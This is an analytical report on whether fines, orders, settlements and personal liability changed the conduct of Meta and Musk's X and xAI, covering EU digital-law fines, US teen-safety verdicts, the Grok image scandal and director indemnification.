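- In July 2023 the EU's highest court cast serious doubt on that argument, and Norway's regulator banned the ads, with a fine of about $100,000 a day. Meta said two weeks later that it would ask Europeans for consent. In November it introduced a monthly fee for users who refused.
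- In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, because users could not get an equivalent free service with less tracking. Meta had already cut the fee and offered less personalised ads in November 2024, while the investigation was under way.
- In December 2025 Meta agreed to give users a clearer choice from January 2026.

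The €200 million fine was about 1% of the legal maximum. The Commission could have backed its order with much larger periodic penalties of up to 5% of Meta's average daily revenue, or about $22 million a day ($8 billion a year). Meta also warned that the changes themselves could have "a significant negative impact" on its European revenue (Swift, 2025). That revenue was about $38 billion in 2024, so a 1% fall would cost $380 million every year, more than the one-off fine.

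These changes are hard to attribute to any single fine. Meta usually acted when a court had rejected its legal argument or an authority was about to force a change, and it usually did only as much as it thought necessary.

### Verdicts and settlements over children in 2026

American juries and states put much more money at stake. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's mental-health problems and awarded only $6 million, but thousands of similar claims were pending. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts.

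On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children, ending a trial in Oakland (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction*, 2026). Up to $17.1 billion of this goes to 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's total of about $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas (*Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). The federal judge approved the main deal the day it was announced (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

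The settlement changes the product itself more than the FTC's orders did. Meta (2026) listed daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, night-time blocks by default and muted notifications during school hours. These measures reduce the time teenagers spend on the apps, which presumably reduces Meta's revenue. The company also urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules, which fits the idea that a founder accepts restrictions more readily if competitors face them too.

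In its third quarter, Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The charge is smaller than $18 billion, probably because some payments are conditional or due years later. It reduced operating profit for the quarter from $22.88 billion to $12.99 billion. The settlement did not noticeably slow Meta's AI programme. Meta spent $34.91 billion on capital investment in the same three months and raised the bottom of its forecast for such spending for the year from $130 billion to $135 billion.

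A New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in civil penalties in a privacy case, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Records $9.89 Billion Legal Charge Tied to Teen Social Media Agreement* (2026). Meta's costs for the quarter are too low to include a charge of that size, which suggests it did not yet consider the loss probable. If the penalty survives, Zuckerberg's share of the loss would be about $3.4 billion. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reported that Meta's stock still rose by as much as 7% after the results, though the rise mostly reflects investors' view of the whole business.

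Meta also announced a new class of non-voting shares for January 2027. It could use them to raise money for AI, or to replace money lost in penalties, without reducing Zuckerberg's share of the votes or making him easier to remove. If Meta increased the total number of shares by 10% this way, his stake would fall from 13.5% to about 12.3%, so he would bear slightly less of the next fine.

### Meta's AI products

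Authorities have so far influenced Meta's AI products mainly through orders and investigations, not fines. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta waited almost a year and added a clearer way to object before it began training in May 2025, and a German court refused to stop the training.

Brazil's data regulator ordered a similar halt in July 2024, threatening a fine of about $9,000 a day. Meta suspended its generative AI features there, and the regulator lifted the ban in late August after the company promised better notices and a way to opt out. So small a fine cannot explain why a company of Meta's size complied. Meta presumably feared stronger measures if it openly defied the regulator.

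In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. In September, the FTC demanded information from Meta and six other companies about how chatbots affect children, for a study that cannot itself end in a fine. Meta later suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide, shortly before a Los Angeles trial over harm to minors, according to *Meta Platforms Pauses Teen AI Characters Before Trial, Q3 Revenue Up 26%*. The timing suggests that publicity and the risk of a jury verdict mattered, but Meta said it was building a new version with parental controls.

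European competition authorities have also objected to a WhatsApp policy that shut out rival AI assistants. In December 2025, Italy ordered Meta to suspend the policy, and Meta exempted Italian users. After the European Commission threatened a similar order in February 2026, Meta offered to admit rivals across the EU for a fee. As with personalised ads, it made a limited concession when an order was close.

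### A cost of doing business?

The financial press disagreed about the 2026 charge. Patton's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* (2026) stressed that revenue easily covered it, while Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026) emphasised that settlements and AI spending put pressure on profit and cash. Both descriptions fit Meta's accounts, but neither shows whether the company will behave differently.

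The argument that fines were just a business cost for Meta is based on its repeated alleged violations. Facebook allegedly began violating the 2012 order almost immediately and continued for years, then faced new allegations about three years after paying $5 billion. Its revenue more than doubled between 2019 and 2025. In Europe, it first changed its legal argument and only later changed its ads.

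Meta's privacy spending, however, suggests that the $5 billion penalty may have had some effect. Meta said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, about 1.3% of its revenue over the period. A company that saw the penalty as a cost of doing business would be unlikely to spend $8 billion to avoid another one, unless it expected the next penalty to be much larger or needed the programme anyway. Meta did need some of the programme anyway, because the GDPR and new state laws require similar work. It also had a strong incentive to include as much spending as it could in the $8 billion figure.

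Spending money does not necessarily improve conduct. Chopra warned in 2019 that the order would produce paperwork, because it let Facebook decide how much privacy users should have. One of the more substantial changes came in 2021, when Facebook shut down its face recognition system and deleted the face templates of more than a billion people, after paying $650 million to settle a private lawsuit in Illinois. But Meta began testing facial recognition again in 2024 to detect scam ads that used celebrities' faces.

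There is little evidence that a fine alone changes Meta's behavior. The evidence is stronger for orders that authorities can keep enforcing, especially when they name a specific change and carry penalties that grow with delay. But the FTC's 2012 order failed for years, so an order without close monitoring may achieve very little.

### Would a company without a controlling founder have done better?

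Meta's record alone cannot show whether founder control explains its repeated violations. Zuckerberg has held a majority of the votes since before the 2012 order, so there is no period without founder control for comparison. Meta is also unusually large, earns almost all its revenue from advertising and attracts more investigations than most companies. Any of these could explain the violations.

A fair test would compare several founder-controlled platforms with widely held ones that broke the same rule, stood to gain a similar share of revenue from doing so and received a similar penalty. Researchers would count new violations per product, adjusting for how often regulators checked, and find out whether the widely held companies' boards replaced or penalized the managers responsible. Equifax, a credit-reporting company with no controlling founder, lost its chief executive within three weeks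 of disclosing a data breach in 2017, before any regulator had fined it. If such departures were typical at widely held companies after privacy violations, founder control would be a more convincing explanation for Meta's behavior.

Twitter is the closest match to Meta, but it had one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. Shareholders' votes did not stop it from using phone numbers that people had provided for security to target ads between 2013 and 2019, even though it was already under an FTC privacy order. The FTC had accused Facebook of the same practice. Twitter paid $150 million in May 2022, about 3% of its annual revenue. It is impossible to tell whether the fine would have made shareholders demand better compliance, because Elon Musk bought the company five months later.

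## Did fines change what X and xAI did?

After buying Twitter in October 2022, Musk renamed it X, and in March 2025 he put it under the same parent company as xAI. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. Later that month, users discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. This timing allows a comparison of how Musk's companies responded to a completed fine and to a new scandal.

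### The three breaches

The fine did not concern Grok or what users may say on X. The Commission did not publish its decision, but Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee did in January 2026. The table draws on the decision and on Fabbri's (2026) analysis, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.

| Breach | Fine | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading blue checkmarks | €45 million | X sold "verified" status to subscribers, and its reviewers spent only 53 to 79 seconds on each account |
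| Inadequate advertising archive | €35 million | Each report took 3 minutes 20 seconds to load, even if it was empty, and a study found only 58% of a sample of ads in the archive |
| Obstructing researchers | €40 million | X had rejected 95.8% of applications for public data by May 2024, and its terms banned automated collection |

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) treats X's checkmarks as the most serious breach because they deceived users directly. It also takes into account how long the breaches lasted (at least 27 months) and X's reach of about 95 million monthly users in the EU. X argued that the rules were vague, it had received no guidance and it had acted in good faith. The Commission rejected these arguments but reduced the fine because the law was new. It gave no formula for calculating the fine from these factors.

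The Commission acknowledged that X might have gained from the breaches through checkmark subscriptions, extra advertising and fees from researchers. But it didn't estimate the gain, and neither did the FTC in its $5 billion settlement with Facebook. At about $8 a month, 225,000 subscribers would have paid X €45 million over the 27 months, before taxes and app-store charges. If the misleading label persuaded more than 225,000 Europeans to subscribe, X profited from the breach even after the fine.

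### Whose turnover counts?

The law caps each fine at 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover, so the cap depends on who the "provider" is. X argued that the provider was only the Irish subsidiary that runs the service in Europe. The Commission decided that the provider was a "single economic unit" made up of that subsidiary, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk, and addressed the decision to all four.

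The Commission's reasoning came from competition law. EU courts presume that a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary's shares has decisive influence over it. The Commission argued that Musk controlled the parent companies, citing in part his own posts announcing changes to the checkmarks and to data access. It held the four jointly and severally liable, so it can collect the whole €120 million from any of them. If the company pays, though, Musk bears the loss only in proportion to his stake. He currently owns about 40% of SpaceX, so his share would be €48 million, or roughly 0.01% of the value of his shares.

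A cap based on Musk's whole group could be far higher. In October 2024, Del Valle (2024) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the EU had warned X it might count the revenue of SpaceX, Neuralink, xAI and the Boring Company. The Digital Services Act borrows its turnover rules from EU merger law, which counts a company's revenue if its controller has more than half its capital or votes, can appoint more than half its board, or has the right to manage its affairs. Tesla's revenue would probably not count, because Musk has far less than half the votes there.

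The Commission asked for the turnover of the whole group, but X supplied only the turnover of X Holdings. The published text conceals that figure, but the Commission said the three fines together were below 6% of it, so it must have been more than €2 billion. Press reports put X's 2024 revenue at about $2.7 billion, or €2.5 billion. On that basis, the 6% cap was €150 million per breach, and the total fine was 27% of the maximum for three breaches. Adding SpaceX's revenue, roughly $13 billion in 2024, raises the cap to about €870 million per breach and makes the total fine less than 5% of the maximum.

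The fine was substantial for X. It came to nearly 5% of a year's revenue, a higher share than Meta lost to any of the European fines in the previous section. But it equaled only about five days of spending at xAI, which was spending almost $29 million a day in 2025.

Because the fine was below the lowest possible cap, the Commission never had to calculate the turnover of Musk's group. The next case may be simpler because SpaceX now owns xAI and X, so the Commission could count SpaceX's revenue through the usual presumption about parent companies, without relying on Musk's personal role. If SpaceX combined with Tesla, which has revenue of about $95 billion a year, the cap would rise from roughly $1.2 billion to almost $7 billion per breach.

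X.AI Holdings is asking the EU's General Court to reject this approach entirely. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), it argues that the Digital Services Act doesn't make everyone with a shareholding link a "provider", and that the Commission cannot borrow an exception from competition law without a clear mandate from legislators. It also objects to paying for a period before it existed, which looks like one of its better arguments because it became X's ultimate parent about 19 months into the 27-month period.

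### How X responded to the fine

Musk replied "Bullshit" under the Commission's post announcing the fine, according to Tom's Guide's *X faces a $140 million fine*. In February 2026, Musk and X.AI Holdings each challenged the decision in court, and X's Irish company and X Holdings brought a third case together (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026, *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*). They have to pay provisionally or provide a guarantee while they appeal, unlike Meta in Ireland.

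X nevertheless started to comply while it fought the fine. It changed the label on its blue checkmarks from "verified" to "premium", according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*. On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan for the other two breaches. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the main commitments:

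- X will make its advertising archive faster and easier to search, publish more information about each ad, and let outside software retrieve the data.
- It will give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster, and stop banning them from collecting the data automatically.
- It has six months to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit and carry out any recommendations.

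The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had reviewed the plan in June. It judged the plan insufficient overall because it found the proposed changes only partly adequate and the audit arrangements too weak. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X had to consider.

This is some evidence that a fine works when further penalties back it up. X could not reduce the €120 million fine by changing its product, but if it defied the decision, the Commission could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for every day of delay. On X's revenue alone, the maximum would be about €340,000 a day, or €125 million a year, slightly more than the original fine. If SpaceX's revenue counted, the daily penalty could be around $2.7 million.

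X may have had other reasons to comply. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, a month before the Commission accepted the plan, and a company preparing a listing has good reason to settle disputes that might worry investors. The changes also cost X fairly little, since it could relabel the checkmarks and keep selling them. A fine may not be necessary for this kind of change. TikTok avoided a penalty over its advertising archive by offering improvements, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Fines Musk's X 120m, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown*.

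X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and the audit follows. A good test would be whether independent researchers can find most of a known sample of ads in the archive and get data within a few weeks of applying. The court could annul the decision before anyone knows the result.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X added a tool that let users ask Grok to edit photographs posted on the site. People used it to show women and children in underwear or sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of images that appeared to show children, so the true number is uncertain.

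X should have anticipated the risk. The Digital Services Act requires it to assess the dangers of its service every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025.

The table sets the main official steps beside the changes to the product.

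| Date | What authorities did | What happened to Grok and X |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 January 2026 | French ministers alerted prosecutors, India demanded a fix within 72 hours, and Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain itself | X threatened users who made illegal images but left the tool available |
| 8–9 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok, and Ofcom's deadline arrived | X restricted Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers |
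| 10–14 January | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom and California's Attorney General opened investigations | X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and that it would block the creation of such images where they were illegal |
| 16 January–1 February | California ordered xAI to stop producing the images, the Philippines blocked Grok, and the Commission opened an investigation | X promised further safeguards, and the three Asian countries restored access |
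| February–March | French police searched X's Paris office, British and Irish data regulators opened inquiries, and a Dutch court threatened penalties of €100,000 a day | Grok still produced sexualised images in tests by Reuters |
| 14 October | Ofcom reported on its evidence and began deciding whether X had broken the law | Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok, and X blocked pornography for users who had not verified their age |

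X first responded by blaming its users, saying that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). At that point regulators had mostly asked questions.

The restriction to paying subscribers came on the day of Ofcom's deadline and one day after the Commission's order to keep documents. It probably reduced the number of images and made their creators easier to identify, but it also turned an abusive feature into a paid one. People could still use the separate Grok app without paying.

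The larger change on 14 January followed two national blocks and Ofcom's formal investigation. Three American senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. No authority had fined X or xAI over the images. So much happened in five days that the order of events cannot show which threat mattered most, but the scope of the restrictions provides some evidence. X blocked the creation of certain images only where they were illegal, which suggests it was responding to the law there. It limited the editing of real people's photographs everywhere, which is easier to explain by publicity or fear of losing access to the app stores.

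The blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had an advantage over a fine because X lost users immediately and could get them back by offering safeguards. X had also given in to Brazil's courts in 2024 after they suspended the whole platform.

Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people after the January changes, even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Once the blocks ended, X had less reason to keep improving the safeguards unless somebody checked them.

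Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. It later found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X. X then changed its systems without being fined, although a fine was possible throughout. Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content and complaints but continued to monitor the age checks.

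Ofcom had a similar result with terrorist material and hate speech. In May 2026 X agreed to review suspected illegal posts within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. X's first quarterly report showed that it had met these targets. But Ofcom remained concerned about how well X handled the content, and a company can meet a speed target by making hasty decisions.

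### Why the December fine did not prevent the scandal

X released the editing tool only a few weeks after the Commission fined it €120 million. If the fine made Musk more cautious about European law in general, it wasn't enough to stop the release. This is weak evidence against fines, though. The two cases involved different duties, and a fine for misleading checkmarks may not make a company more careful about images. xAI had also probably built most of the tool already.

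The controversy may also have been good for business. Vergnolle links to a March 2026 report in *Le Monde* that French prosecutors, who are conducting a criminal investigation, suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to increase X's value. They had not proved this. But investors didn't seem very worried. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, during the worst of the scandal. The price in its merger with SpaceX a month later is weaker evidence of investors' confidence, because Musk controlled both companies.

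If the combined revenue of SpaceX, xAI and X were $20 billion, the maximum fine for one breach of the Digital Services Act would be $1.2 billion, or about 0.1% of SpaceX's $1.25 trillion valuation in February. If Musk thought looser image rules would add more than $1.2 billion to the company's value, even the certainty of the maximum fine would not deter him. The images mostly harmed outsiders, so large reputational losses were unlikely.

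The fine would be more likely to deter a release if Musk expected the feature to attract few lasting users, because paid image tools on X alone could hardly add $1.2 billion to the company's value. It would be less likely to deter him if he saw the tool as a way to make Grok the best-known chatbot with few restrictions.

### Where the cases stand

| Case | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| EU fine of €120 million | Three court challenges pending; audit due after the six-month deadline in January 2027 |
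| EU investigation of Grok | Still undecided on 3 December 2026 |
| Ofcom investigation of X | Open; Ofcom has been deciding since October whether X broke the law |
| British and Irish data-protection inquiries | Opened in February 2026 |
| French criminal investigation | Still under way in March 2026 |
| California's action against xAI | Attorney General ordered xAI to stop in January 2026 |
| Dutch court case | Court threatened daily penalties in March 2026 |

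Ofcom's case also shows how a company's structure can limit a penalty. In February 2026 Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*. The Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography providers and services that let users share content with each other, so many chatbots are partly or wholly outside it. Ofcom can act against Grok on X but may have much less power over the same model in a separate app.

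A fine may also be hard to collect. By October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total, according to *Online Safety Act*, its letter to a parliamentary committee (Griffiths, 2026). Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the fined providers were small and based overseas. Griffiths expects large companies to pay more often because they usually have British assets that Ofcom can seize, so the figure is a poor estimate of *p* for X.

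The EU's new ban on nudification apps gives regulators another way to impose fines, with a slightly higher maximum than the Digital Services Act allows. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban will help if the Commission doesn't vigorously enforce the rules it already has. The two laws could deter the next release only if developers expect a decision much sooner than a year after the harm.

### How political backing lowers the expected fine

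Political backing can lower *p* at several stages, because a regulator has to open a case, decide against the company, and then win in court and collect the money. If the chances of these three steps are 80%, 70% and 80%, the company has about a 45% chance of paying. If support from a powerful government reduces them to 60%, 50% and 70%, the chance of paying falls to 21%. The chance of each step has fallen by less than 30%, but the fine needed to deter a violation worth $200 million has risen from about $450 million to $950 million.

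A regulator that fears retaliation may also choose a smaller fine, which lowers *F*. In X's case the pressure has been quite direct. President Trump called the fine censorship. A few weeks after the fine, the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act. The House Judiciary Committee's Republicans called the fine disproportionate and accused the Commission of punishing X because it "permits free debate", according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026).

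On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in the EU's General Court. According to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), Brett Shumate, head of the department's civil division, argued that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies that were not present or operating within its jurisdiction. The department also warned that the fine could significantly affect other American companies that provide digital services in Europe.

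This argument is stronger for X's American parent companies and Musk than for its Irish subsidiary, which clearly operates in the EU. American courts generally treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate, and hold the parent liable only if it took part in the wrongdoing or abused that separation. European competition law attributes a subsidiary's conduct to its parent much more readily. The Commission would answer that tens of millions of Europeans use X and that people outside the Irish subsidiary make the important decisions about the platform. If the court accepted only the argument about the American parents, the Irish company might still owe the fine, but future fines could have a much lower cap.

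Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to pass laws protecting its citizens and was enforcing them objectively. He said that the Commission had plenty of evidence, that the court would decide, and that the case would not affect wider relations with Washington. Nearly half of the companies under the Act's strictest rules are not American (EU Law Analysis, 2025), which somewhat weakens the charge that the Commission targets Americans.

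Nothing so far proves that American pressure has reduced a penalty. The Commission fined X, and it opened the Grok investigation a month after the sanctions. It also accepted X's action plan over the Board's objections and had not decided the Grok case after ten months, but both could have happened without any pressure, and the first investigation took two years. Deterrence depends on Musk's own estimate of *p*, which open support from his government has probably lowered.

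The political support may not last. Musk and Trump attacked each other publicly in 2025 before their relations improved. A founder who breaks a rule today may have to pay under a less friendly administration. This is one reason political support reduces the expected fine but doesn't eliminate it.

The backing can have a more direct effect inside the United States. The civil-rights group NAACP and others sued xAI for powering a $20 billion data centre in Mississippi, near Memphis, with dozens of gas turbines run without a permit. They allege that the turbines break the federal Clean Air Act and endanger the health of nearby residents. State regulators had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that didn't yet need a permit. In July 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case. Cook and Chan describe this as an intervention in defence of Musk's company.

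The same department normally represents the federal government against polluters in court, so there is little chance that it will seek a fine here. But the Clean Air Act also lets private groups sue, so *p* is not zero. The maximum penalty is about $124,000 a day for each violation, or $3.8 million a month. If xAI's cost of capital is 10% a year, leaving a $20 billion data centre idle costs about $167 million a month. The court would have to count 44 separate violations every day for the maximum penalty to match that. But an order to switch off the turbines could cost xAI as much as the delay it was trying to avoid.

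## Does making the founder personally liable work better?

The European Commission addressed its fine on X to Musk as well as his companies, but if SpaceX pays, he bears the loss only in proportion to his stake. Personal liability avoids this dilution by putting the whole penalty on the founder. For a founder with 13% of the equity, one dollar of expected personal penalty deters as much as about $7.70 of expected corporate fine. But personal penalties are harder to impose, and founders can often get someone else to pay them.

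### Four kinds of personal penalty

| Penalty | What the other side usually has to prove | Can someone else pay? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | The person broke a rule, often through carelessness or worse | Sometimes | Musk paid $20 million in 2018 over a tweet about Tesla |
| Damages | The person's wrongdoing caused a loss | Often | A jury found Musk liable to Twitter's investors in 2026 |
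| Ban from office | The person is unfit or committed a serious breach | No | Musk had to give up the chair of Tesla's board for three years |
| Criminal penalty | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including knowledge or intent | Fines sometimes, prison never | Changpeng Zhao of Binance served four months |

The first and third examples come from the same case, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Musk of misleading investors by tweeting that he had "funding secured" to buy out Tesla's shareholders. Musk later wrote on Twitter that the fine had been "worth it". The ban had a more visible effect, since Robyn Denholm replaced him as chair and still holds the post, but Musk remained chief executive.

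Becker saw prison as a supplement for offenders who couldn't pay a large enough fine. Billionaires, by contrast, could pay almost any fine, but losing a few million dollars hardly affects their lives, while a month in prison takes as much time from them as from anyone else.

### Why punish individuals as well as companies?

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that the state may have reason to punish employees whom a company can already discipline, because an employee may cause far more harm than the company can make the employee pay for. In their example, an accident does $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care, which costs the employee $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm by $15,000. But the most the company can do after an accident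 is withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. Cutting the risk of that loss by three percentage points is worth only $970 to the employee, who therefore doesn't take care.

If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, taking care is worth $4,000 to the employee, which is more than it costs. The company has to pay higher wages to make up for the risk of a fine, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents.

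The case for public penalties is stronger for a controlling founder, whom the company can't dismiss or discipline at all. But Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the company wants its employees to be careful because it pays for their accidents. When the founder makes the company's decisions, nobody else inside it can require the founder to be careful.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) addresses why the law should punish companies at all. Individual liability would be enough if everyone were rational and could pay for the harm they did. The paper gives three reasons why it often isn't: wrongdoers lack the money, the state finds it expensive to catch and punish them, and some people don't respond rationally to penalties. Only the first reason is weak for a billionaire. A company can often investigate its own staff more cheaply than the state can, but it is unlikely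 to collect evidence against the person who controls it.

The two papers also differ on whether a company should pay less when an individual pays too. Polinsky and Shavell would subtract the individual's fine from the company's, because the company already bears it through higher wages. Arlen and Kraakman would keep the full corporate penalty for deliberate wrongdoing, because a company doesn't compensate employees for the risk of punishment for acts it didn't want. Neither reason quite fits a founder who runs the company and wants the violation. But the legal caps keep corporate fines well below the harm a serious AI accident could do, so there is little reason to reduce them further.

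### Proving what the founder knew

Polinsky and Shavell recommend making companies pay for all the harm they cause, but punishing individuals only if they were careless. This gives individuals a strong reason to meet the standard of care, because those who meet it are not punished. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes making developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. That proposal would fit Polinsky and Shavell's rule for companies.

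Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness, so prosecutors must prove what the founder knew or intended. Suppose a regulator has a one in three chance of making the company pay, but only a one in ten chance of proving the founder's knowledge. A $100 million personal fine would then deter a founder with 13% of the equity as much as a $231 million corporate fine. If the founder held 42%, roughly Musk's stake in SpaceX, the same personal fine would deter only as much as a $71 million corporate fine. A personal penalty can therefore lose its advantage because it is harder to prove the case, although a personal fine could still add to a corporate fine that has reached its legal cap.

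A rule that punishes founders only for what they knew also encourages them to avoid learning about safety problems. They can ask staff not to send them safety reports, or discuss the worst results only by phone so there is no record that they knew. A duty to take reasonable steps avoids this problem, because a founder who didn't know is still liable if a reasonable person would have asked.

But the wider the duty, the greater the risk that courts will punish founders who did nothing wrong. Polinsky and Shavell warn that people who fear being wrongly punished may take too much care or give up worthwhile activities. Suppose an innocent founder with 13% of the equity has a 2% chance of wrongly paying $1 billion. The expected loss is $20 million. Because the founder bears only 13% of what the company spends, the founder would be willing to spend up to $154 million of its money to avoid that loss.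 Some of the money might pay for useful safety tests, but some would go on lawyers and needless delays. Too much caution is probably a smaller mistake than too little when the danger is a catastrophe, but probably not when the duty is routine record-keeping.

Governments can also misuse the threat of personal liability. In 2021, Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny after Russian authorities threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. A threat strong enough to make founders obey the law may work even when the law is bad.

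### The shareholder suit against Zuckerberg

In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook shareholders brought a derivative suit. In such a suit, shareholders sue directors or officers on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company. The Facebook shareholders alleged that the board had failed to stop repeated privacy violations. After Facebook settled with the FTC for $5 billion in 2019, they also alleged that the board had overpaid to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They sought at least $7 billion, according to Insurance Journal.

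A founder would have a strong financial motive to do what the shareholders alleged. Suppose Zuckerberg had expected a personal case to cost him $100 million. With about 13% of the equity, he would have been better off if Facebook paid up to $770 million extra to prevent it. Personal penalties are powerful because a founder bears the full amount rather than just his share of a company penalty, but this also gives him a reason to avoid them with other shareholders' money. Regulators can prevent this by refusing to drop claims against individuals in return for a larger payment from the company.

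The shareholders still had to prove that something like this happened. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), their lawsuit led to the first trial of claims based on *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware ruling on directors' duty to oversee their company. Such claims are hard to win because directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly ignoring warnings.

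The trial began on 16 July 2025 and ended the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. He and the other defendants settled for $190 million, all of it from insurance policies that covered Meta's directors and officers, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. The board also agreed to new rules on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblower protection. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reported that the court approved the deal in April 2026.

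The defendants denied all the allegations, and no court ruled on whether the board had overpaid the FTC. A settlement for about 3% of the amount sought could mean that the case was weak, or that the defendants wanted to avoid testifying and the shareholders feared getting nothing. The settlement is therefore very weak evidence about what the board did in 2019.

The case shows much more clearly how insurance weakens personal liability. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of the settlement plus $4.8 million in expenses, which would leave Meta with at least $128 million. If the insurers eventually recovered the full $190 million from Meta through higher premiums, Meta would be about $62 million worse off, and Zuckerberg's share of that loss would be about $8 million. If he had paid the whole settlement himself, he would have lost more than 20 times as much.

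### Who really pays?

Companies protect their directors through indemnification and insurance. With indemnification, the company itself pays the director's penalties, damages or legal costs. With insurance, an outside insurer pays them, and the company normally pays the premiums.

Delaware law lets a company indemnify directors for fines and damages in cases brought by outsiders, provided they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. In a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, the company can normally pay only the directors' legal costs, because otherwise it would be paying damages to itself. But it may buy insurance for losses it could not indemnify, which is how Zuckerberg and the other defendants could settle without using their own money.

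This protection is very common. Admati and colleagues quote Alphabet's promise to indemnify its directors and executive officers "to the fullest extent permitted by Delaware law", and note that Volkswagen paid to settle criminal charges against two of its executives. Insurance policies usually exclude deliberate crime and fraud, but often only after a final judgment that the defendant can no longer appeal. Such judgments are rare, according to Admati and colleagues. A defendant who settles normally keeps the cover, so insurance encourages defendants to settle, and many allegations are never tested in court.

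Insurers could in principle discipline directors by charging careless companies more. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, two American law professors who interviewed people in the industry, found that insurers did very little to monitor the companies they covered. Polinsky and Shavell nevertheless think individuals should be allowed to insure themselves, provided that the company and the individual together pay for the full harm. Under the current caps on AI fines, they often won't.

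Some laws forbid companies from reimbursing individuals for penalties. The American law against foreign bribery bars a company from paying its executives' fines, directly or indirectly. American bank regulators prohibit both indemnification and insurance for the civil penalties they impose on individuals. In Britain, a company may not indemnify its directors for criminal fines or regulatory penalties. These bans are only partly effective at a founder-controlled company, because a friendly board could raise the founder's pay by the amount of the fine. They would work better if regulators could also recover any pay rise meant to get around them.

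The founder may even insure the directors himself. In 2020, Tesla decided not to renew its directors' insurance because the premiums were too high, and Musk agreed to personally provide similar cover for a time. Directors who rely on the founder to pay their legal bills are probably less likely to oppose him.

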